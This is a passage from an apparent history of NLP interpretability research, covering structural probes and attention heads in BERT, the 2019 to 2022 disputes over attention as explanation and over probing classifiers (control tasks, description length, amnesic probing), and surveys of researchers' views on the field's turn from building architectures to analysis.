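The squares matter because squared distances between points can match the distances in a tree exactly. Suppose each step in the tree has its own direction, with *rust* at (0,0,0), *keys* at (1,0,0), *to* at (1,1,0) and *cabinets* at (1,1,1). The squared distance from *cabinets* to *rust* is then $1+1+1=3$, which is the number of steps between them in the tree. Ordinary distances can't match the tree exactly once a word has three dependents, because each pair of dependents would have to be 2 apart with the governor halfway between them,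 and one point can't be the midpoint of all three pairs.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) report in *What Does BERT Look At?* that the structural probe, applied to BERT, recovers 80% of a tree's links when their direction is ignored. Their baseline of always choosing the next word as the governor is right 26% of the time, but it also has to get the direction right, so it would score higher on the structural probe's easier task. Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe for each word's depth in the tree, and it worked best in layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large.

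Later researchers extended the method and found its limits. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which one linear probe recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in every language tested, which suggests that the languages share a subspace for syntax. It also reports that BERT matched one convention for drawing dependency trees better than another in most languages. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances cannot represent the type or direction of each link, so the probe would not distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with Tenney's expected layer metric to trace how the tree builds up through the network.

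Because the probe is trained on linguists' annotated trees, it cannot show whether BERT would have arrived at those trees by itself. Zhiyong Wu and colleagues derived trees without training a probe, by measuring how much each word affects BERT's prediction of every other word. According to Rogers and colleagues, Wu's team found some syntactic structure, but it did not look much like the linguists' annotations.

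### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues, who included Manning, examined BERT's attention instead of its vectors. They presented the work at BlackboxNLP in Florence in 2019. To set the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that word $i$ gives to word $j$, a head turns each word's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then mixes the values by these weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^{\top} k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

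Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a marker that closes each text in the input. An even spread over the 128 tokens would have given each of the two separators about 1/128. They suspected that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. Derivatives supported the idea by showing that, from layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to the separator would hardly have affected BERT's output.

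They then treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a parser that needs no training. For every word in a set of parsed newspaper sentences, they took the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. The baseline picked the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word, using whichever offset worked best for each relation.

| Relation | Best attention head | Fixed offset |
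|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates their scores a little, but it can hardly explain a margin of 47 points for direct objects. For other relations the heads barely beat the baseline, and no head came close to parsing whole sentences. One head was surprisingly good at coreference, finding a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple rule-based system and 52% for matching the main word.

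To find out how much syntax the heads hold together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combines them. The probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

where $k$ runs over the heads and training sets only the weights $w_k$ and $u_k$. This probe found the right governor for 61% of words. It reached 77% when the weights could depend on GloVe vectors for the two words, so that a pair like *the* and *cat* relies mainly on the determiner head. A small network that had the word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58%. Much of the 77% is therefore available without BERT, and the attention maps add about 19 points. The same probe on a BERT with random weights above the word vectors scored 30%.

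Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Clark and colleagues said they wanted instead to find out what the model had learned, whether or not it used a given head in a particular task.

### Removing heads from a translation system

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked which attention heads a model needs. They studied transformers that translate from English into Russian, German or French, each with 48 encoder heads, and identified three main roles. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads find a grammatical relation clearly more often than a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed offset. In every model, one head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

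To remove heads, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} P(g_i \neq 0)$$

The formula uses the probability that each gate is open because training cannot directly minimise the number of open gates, which changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, and a larger $\lambda$ closed more of them. The decoder's weights stayed fixed, so the decoder could not learn to take over the function of a removed encoder head.

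Keeping 10 of the 48 encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on a standard English–Russian dataset. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. When 17 heads were left, they still covered every role the researchers had identified. Heads with clear positional and syntactic roles were removed last. With even fewer heads, some positional heads also began to track syntax.

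This is stronger evidence than a match between attention and a treebank, since removing the heads tests whether the system depends on them. It doesn't show that the removed heads did nothing in the original model, because the encoder had time to adapt. The spare heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues cut the whole translator from 144 heads to 26, its BLEU score fell from 29.6 to 28.9, but a translator trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached 28.4.

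Other groups soon found that many of BERT's heads were dispensable too. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a reason. In its simplified mathematical model, one head per hidden feature of the data is roughly enough, and removing the rest does little harm.

### Asking BERT for facts

Because BERT predicts missing words, researchers can also query it without training a probe. Fabio Petroni and colleagues did so in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), using a test called LAMA (short for "language model analysis"). LAMA draws on collections of facts, most of which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A template turns each fact into a sentence with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks all the words in a fixed vocabulary as fillers and is scored on how high it ranks the correct one. For some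 kinds of relation, BERT did about as well as methods that draw on a knowledge base.

Some of those answers were guesses based on names. As Rogers and colleagues report, Nina Poerner and colleagues found that BERT tends to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian, even when this is wrong. Most people with such names probably are Italian, so this tendency raises the score without any information about the individuals. A later version of the test, LAMA-UHN, leaves out facts that can be guessed from a name.

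The templates also distort the result, but usually by lowering the score. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", which may get a worse answer than "Obama worked as a ___". Because wording matters in this way, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as a lower bound on what the model has stored, and notes that a more varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. But tuning a prompt on known facts may produce one that favours the most common answers, and a single score cannot separate these effects.

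The format also limits what the test can measure. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) observes that most tests of this kind accept only answers that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that "birds have ___" has several good answers, but the scoring tends to ignore all but one. A model that can retrieve facts may also be unable to reason with them. In one experiment described in the BERTology survey, BERT could fill in that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

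### Findings that did not fit together

The survey contains many such mismatches. BERT predicted the right verb form even in meaningless sentences, yet Allyson Ettinger found that shuffling the words or removing the subject and object did not alter its predictions. Probes recovered the types of named entities well, but replacing the names changed 85% of a coreference system's predictions. BERT-base beat the larger version on subject-verb agreement. Rogers and colleagues suggest that many tasks may not require the syntactic information in BERT, because extra training on parsing made little difference to its results on other tasks.

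Studies of attention heads also disagreed. Voita's group had found that most heads in their translation model were syntactic before pruning. Sai Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads in BERT had no pattern that could be linguistic, and that some of these heads survived pruning. Kovaleva's group raised BERT's scores by up to 3.2 points by switching some heads off. These studies used different models, tasks and ways of removing heads, so the survey calls the evidence inconclusive.

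Changing only the method could reverse a result. For example, RoBERTa did worse than BERT under one method of extracting trees from attention and better under another. Most studies had used only one test, which Rogers and colleagues concluded was not enough.

Researchers kept studying BERT long after larger models had replaced it at the top of the rankings. Graichen and colleagues collected 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. The number of papers per year peaked in 2022. BERT accounted for 30% of the individual results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%.

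## Disputes over what attention and probes show, 2018 to 2022

Most findings about BERT came from attention maps or probes. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and whether a probe's accuracy measures what the model has learned. Their results narrowed the claims that either method could support.

### Different attention, same prediction

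In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, answer questions, or judge inferences. In most of these networks, a bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions and computes a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. Attention gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, the weights sum to 1, and the network predicts from the weighted average:

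$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Many papers displayed the attention weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. One of the two researchers had himself presented attention as a way to interpret models.

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, the kind of measure Li's group had called salience, and with the change in output after deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, attention and gradients had an average $\tau$ of 0.37, which means they agreed on about 68%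 of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. When the network classified posts as being about hockey or baseball, $\tau$ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

Li's group had found that gradients can also mislead, so attention's poor agreement with them doesn't prove that attention is wrong. But gradients and word deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Agreement with attention also rose sharply, to about 0.65 on film reviews, when the researchers replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. They suspected that the LSTM caused the poor agreement, because its hidden state at the word *waste* may carry information from the whole review, so a large attention weight there need not mean that *waste* mattered.

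If attention weights explain a model's output, changing them should change the output. Jain and Wallace tested this by changing only the attention and keeping the hidden states fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and for many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap, and it was often close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted *waste* and the new ones highlighted *was*, but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

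The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose every hidden state in a review gives $\theta \cdot h_t = -4.6$, because the LSTM has spread information about the sentiment across all the positions. Any weights that sum to 1 then give a total of −4.6, and $\sigma(-4.6)$ is about 0.01. Real hidden states are less uniform than this, but in a long text many different weightings can still give the same result.

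There were exceptions, such as recognising diabetes from a discharge summary. In this task, changing the attention did change the prediction for patients who had the diagnosis, probably because a few words in the summary were enough to identify it.

### Erasing words until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently applied an easier test to attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not whether each hidden state represents the word at its position. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final classifier again. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting the first to zero changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

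Erasing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random item, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in networks that attend to whole sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of test documents. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

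Serrano and Smith therefore erased attention weights from the top of the ranking down until the predicted class changed, which should take few erasures if the ranking is good. Attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by gradients usually did better still. In all 16 networks they trained with an encoder before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Without an encoder, each vector held information only about its own word, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the finding that the LSTM weakens the link between attention weights and words. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a model's decision.

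### The reply

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter first replied to Jain and Wallace in a blog post. After an online discussion, Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of the points. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the code that Jain and Wallace had released to reproduce the results and build a full response.

That response, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), accepts that attention agrees poorly with gradients and word deletion but objects to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the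 original one false, because people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the network reduces each review to one number, so it is no surprise that many weightings produce the same number.

They then proposed four tests. In the simplest, they set all the attention weights equal and retrained the networks. On the two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01. The networks hardly needed attention there, so manipulating it reveals little about whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

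For the second test, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting weights. Attention stayed much the same from run to run on sentences from film reviews. For patients without diabetes, it varied a good deal even without an adversary, which makes the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less striking.

The third test asks whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that looks at each word in isolation and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. In the fourth, they trained a whole adversarial network $a$ to copy the predictions of the original network $b$ while attending to different words, by minimising

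$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how much the predictions differ, the second measures how much the attention differs, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This adversary's weights were also used in the simple model.

| F1 of the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
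| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than the simple model's own learned weights, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly on three of the four datasets, and worse than equal weights on two of them. The comparison on diabetes is a little unfair, because the adversary used there had an F1 of only 0.690, down from 0.775 for the original.

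Weights that pick out predictive words will help almost any model, so this test doesn't show whether the LSTM relied on those words for its own prediction, which was the point in dispute. The LSTM may have spread the same evidence over other positions.

The trained adversaries also partly confirmed the original claim. Networks whose attention clearly differed from the original model's matched its F1 scores on all four datasets, though their attention generally could not differ as much as the attention Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text. For the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that, given these results, anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction should be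 cautious.

The warning against reading an LSTM's attention map as a list of reasons still held after this debate, but the general claim in the title of Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* did not, because the answer depends on the encoder, the task and what one means by an explanation. Attention may also be easy to manipulate only in classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the trained adversary on question answering and inference, where it failed to produce different attention. Most of the experiments also used a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, so they don't directly establish what the 144 attention heads of BERT-base show.

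Some researchers responded by redesigning attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several such proposals, including sparse attention, extra training objectives, and accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also reports that Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova had asked why people worried about the faithfulness of attention when salience measures already existed to explain predictions.

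### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the word "explanation". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which papers often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A second network trained on human-written explanations could produce very plausible explanations that are not guaranteed to be faithful.

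The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust a reason that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They described a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advised against using people's ratings, human-annotated explanations or users' performance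 to judge faithfulness. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) studied whether attention maps improve people's understanding of a model, so by this standard it measures how useful the maps are but does not establish whether they are faithful.

How to test faithfulness directly is harder to say, because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

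- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary relies on this.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights relies mainly on this.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Tests that erase the highlighted words, such as Serrano and Smith's, rely on this.

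Jacovi and Goldberg did not commit to these three assumptions, all of which are doubtful. Craven and Shavlik's decision trees from the 1990s could imitate a network's outputs through quite different steps, which counts against the first assumption.

They also objected to the habit of refuting an explanation method with a single counterexample. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose information and be wrong somewhere. Anyone who looks for a failure will therefore find one, and every method will be judged "not faithful". They wanted measures of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. The attention experiments fit this view, since attention agreed much better with other measures when the encoder was simple, and it behaved as an explanation should for patients with diabetes.

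Their distinction became standard vocabulary, but the field has been slow to develop the measures they asked for. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because tests of it rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

The dispute over probes started with a baseline in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). Zhang and Bowman compared LSTMs trained on four tasks, including translation and language modelling. They probed each one for 45 part-of-speech tags and for 1,327 supertags, which are much finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. As the baseline, they probed an untrained LSTM whose weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.

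With all the available probe training data, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags. The untrained network had learned no grammar, so most of the probe's accuracy must have had another source. Random weights alter the word vectors but preserve information about the words, and Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe could still identify each word and its neighbours and memorise which tags went with which combinations.

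They checked this in two ways. First, they trained the probe to identify a neighbouring word, and it did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Second, they cut the probe's training data to 1%, which left it little to memorise. The untrained network then scored below all the trained ones, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. It had evidently learned something about syntax that the untrained network lacked, but an ordinary probing experiment would have largely hidden the difference.

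### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network fixed and changed the task, the reverse of what Zhang and Bowman had done. They probed ELMo, a widely used set of word representations from 2018 produced by LSTM language models that read text in both directions.

A control task for part-of-speech tagging works like this:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. *Dog* might get the tag for prepositions and *run* the tag for determiners.
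2. Relabel the whole corpus, giving every occurrence of *run* the same random tag whatever its context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy.

Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, so its accuracy shows how well it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task:

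$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

For ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a small network gave almost the same accuracy on real tags but very different selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, trained with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
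| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units helped and hardly reduced its accuracy on real tags.

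Selectivity could also change conclusions about layers. Earlier studies had found parts of speech easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise closer to the input. On an untrained network, accuracy was 96.3% and selectivity 20.6. By accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer looks barely better than the untrained network, but its higher selectivity suggests that it learned a good deal. The same doubt applies to any ranking of layers by probe accuracy, including some of the evidence for a pipeline in BERT.

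Simple probes can be less accurate, however. When the task was to find each word's governor in the parse tree, the simplest probe found 89.0% and a network with one hidden layer found 92.3%. The network scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, giving it a selectivity of −0.7. Its extra accuracy over the simplest probe may reflect memorisation or syntactic information that the simplest probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang thought the simple probe did miss some information, because larger probes kept an advantage even after being tuned for selectivity.

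Tiago Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need baselines but doubted that the control task was a good one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they pointed out that *love* can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem with a probe that obtains the tags by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier. This probe had the worst selectivity of those tested, scoring 74.5% on random tags, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself.

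### How much information, and how hard to get at

Pimentel's group also had a more basic objection. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a property such as the part of speech of one of its words, and $R$ the network's representation. The mutual information $I(T;R)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. The network computes $R$ from $S$ and from nothing else about the example, so a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives

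$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

A sentence's representation can't hold more information about a linguistic property than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences have the same representation, one could in principle recover the sentence from its representation, so both hold the same amount of information. Under this condition, BERT's representations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text, and so do those of a network with random weights. This generalizes what Zhang and Bowman had found with their untrained LSTM.

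It also turns the advice about simple probes upside down. If $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose two tags are equally common, so that the entropy $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the representation holds at least 0.5 bits of information about the tag. A larger probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that it holds at least 0.8 bits, which is closer to the true amount. The most accurate probe available therefore gives the best estimate of how much information the representation holds.

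Pimentel's argument is sound, but most people who trained probes wanted to know what the network had done with a sentence's words, not whether its grammar can be worked out from them. Encrypting a sentence with a reversible code preserves all its information, but nobody would say that the code reveals its syntax. Given this argument, a probing result makes more sense as a measure of how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract a property from a representation. That measure varies with the classifier and how much training it gets.

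Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a way to measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that two people both have the representations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the representations make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both people train the same probe on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ words in the first block, the total length is

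$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i \ge 1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. Take 1,000 words with four possible tags, in blocks of 100, 300 and 600 (the numbers are invented). The first block costs 2 bits per word, or 200 bits. Suppose that for representation A the probe then gives each correct tag a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit per word, and after the second block a probability of 0.8, which costs about 0.32 bits. The total is $200 + 300 + 193 = 693$ bits. For representation B the probe has learned nothing useful after the first block and still pays 2 bits per word for the second, but catches up by the third. Its total is 993 bits. An ordinary probe trained on all the data would rate A and B equally, while the code length shows that the pattern in A is easier to learn.

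A probe that has to memorise each word needs many examples, so its message is long. The message length therefore reflects in one number the effect that Zhang and Bowman had seen by cutting the training data to 1%. Voita and Titov report that the results are more stable than those of standard probes and don't require a manual search for probe settings.

### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

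Description length measures how easily a probe can extract a property, but the model may not use that property. Giulianelli's group had tested for use by shifting an LSTM's vectors towards the right answer. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues instead removed a property from BERT's representation and observed how its word predictions changed.

To remove parts of speech, they trained a linear probe for them and then deleted the directions that the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$, the new vector is

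$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), and a probe that uses only the component along $w$ now gets the same value for every word. Another probe might find parts of speech along other directions, so the researchers repeated the procedure until linear probes failed. They then passed the altered vector to the layer that predicts the missing word. Deleting many directions is likely to do some damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

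Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's high accuracy on a property does not mean that the model uses that property for its predictions. They also applied their method layer by layer to revisit the claim that BERT follows the classical pipeline, and proposed a different interpretation of what the layers contribute. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by showing that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

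Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a model could still use the property in a nonlinear form. It may also remove information correlated with the property. If nouns are usually near the ends of sentences, for example, deleting information about nouns could delete some information about position. An unchanged output is therefore good evidence that the model didn't need the linear signal, but a changed output is harder to attribute to the property alone. Later causal methods, such as activation patching, avoid some of these problems by replacing values in the network with values from another input.

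### A review, and what people did afterwards

Yonatan Belinkov, who had written the 2019 survey with Glass, summarized the arguments in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), which *Computational Linguistics* published in 2022. He reviewed the method's promises and shortcomings, including the lack of agreed baselines, the choice of classifier, and the gap between what a probe can find and what the model uses. Researchers still cite it as the standard overview of the debate.

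It is harder to tell whether practice improved, though some researchers did adopt the controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns every word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang had done, and reports selectivity beside accuracy. Control tasks also appear in the AI safety literature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probes and takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, a stronger conclusion than Pimentel's group would have accepted.

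Other evidence suggests that not everyone learned this lesson. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) deals with a newer kind of probe, a direction found by subtracting the average internal vector for one set of prompts from the average for another. It reviews the critiques from Zhang and Bowman to Belinkov and describes them as a discipline that its own subfield lacks. Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't transfer directly, because these probes aren't trained on the examples used to test them, so the researchers compared their results with both random labels and random directions. The same objections have since been raised against other new methods.

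Attention maps also remain in use, sometimes with a warning. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word after being told not to use it. The attention patterns were nearly identical whether or not the model obeyed, and the paper cautions that attention weights show how information is routed but don't directly show whether the model uses it. Examples like these show that researchers still raise the critiques, but a handful of papers can't establish how many follow them.

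## Why researchers turned from building architectures to studying trained models

The typical paper of 2015 proposed a new network, whereas the later disputes over attention and probes were about how to study existing ones. A common account is that NLP as a whole moved from designing networks to understanding them. People have proposed several causes. Pre-trained transformers left fewer architectures to invent, and training them cost more than most universities could pay. Free models and software made analysis cheap. Researchers also lost trust in leaderboards, and linguists and cognitive scientists found a new role.

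BERT and the cost of large models can't have started the turn to analysis, though they may explain why it continued. Linzen's group published its agreement test in 2016, and the first BlackboxNLP workshop had already filled its programme when Google released BERT in October 2018. Most of the networks in those early studies were LSTMs that a university group could train itself.

### What researchers said

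For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They asked each person how the field had changed since they started out. About 69% were academics and the rest worked in industry. All had at least three relevant publications and most worked in North America, so the study provides little evidence about newcomers, people who left the field, or researchers in Asia.

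Participants described a cycle. After an important paper, many researchers show that the new method works on one task after another, which Gururaja and colleagues call the exploit phase. One participant compared the rise of BERT with the period after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, when every other computer vision paper seemed to fine-tune a similar network on a new dataset. Eventually such results stop being surprising and become harder to publish. In the explore phase that follows, researchers look for the method's flaws, and work on interpretability, bias and efficiency becomes more prominent. This work also had higher status. One mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "just push numbers" and left that to graduate students.

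This account fits the BERT years fairly well, but it treats the turn to analysis as a recurring phase rather than a permanent change. By the time of the interviews, several participants already saw prompting research as a new round of exploit work. They also counted some new architectures as exploration, so analysis was only one way to explore.

The NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), covered more people. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who had written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. They received 327 responses in May and June 2022, about 5% of everyone eligible. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the field on a four-level scale with no neutral option, then predicted how many others would agree. The percentages leave out people who took no side.

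| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
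| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |

Respondents were much more sceptical of scale and benchmarks than they thought their colleagues were. Michael and colleagues point out that such mistaken beliefs can affect what people work on, for example if a young researcher avoids a topic because they expect reviewers not to value it.

Half of the respondents doubted research on explainable models, and between 37% and 50% thought that most research on interpreting black-box models was on the wrong track, the same range as for research on new architectures. Analysis therefore had no clearly better reputation than the work it had supposedly replaced. Some respondents objected that "on the wrong track" could mean either asking the wrong question or finding the wrong answer, and many others said they knew too little to judge.

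These doubts came from a sample that included many people from the subfield. When asked to list all their recent areas of work, 31% of respondents included interpretability and analysis, second only to machine learning for NLP at 39%. The true share among NLP researchers may be lower, because the survey reached many people through Twitter and the organisers' own contacts. Americans were also overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members.

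### Fewer architectures to invent

Pre-training changed what researchers designed. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows a set of tasks through papers from 2012 to 2021 and records when researchers started to treat a task as a different kind of problem. For example, they can find the names in a text by labelling every word or by asking a question-answering system which people the text mentions. Such changes became more frequent in recent years, especially after pre-trained models appeared, because recasting a task in a form that these models already handled well was useful.

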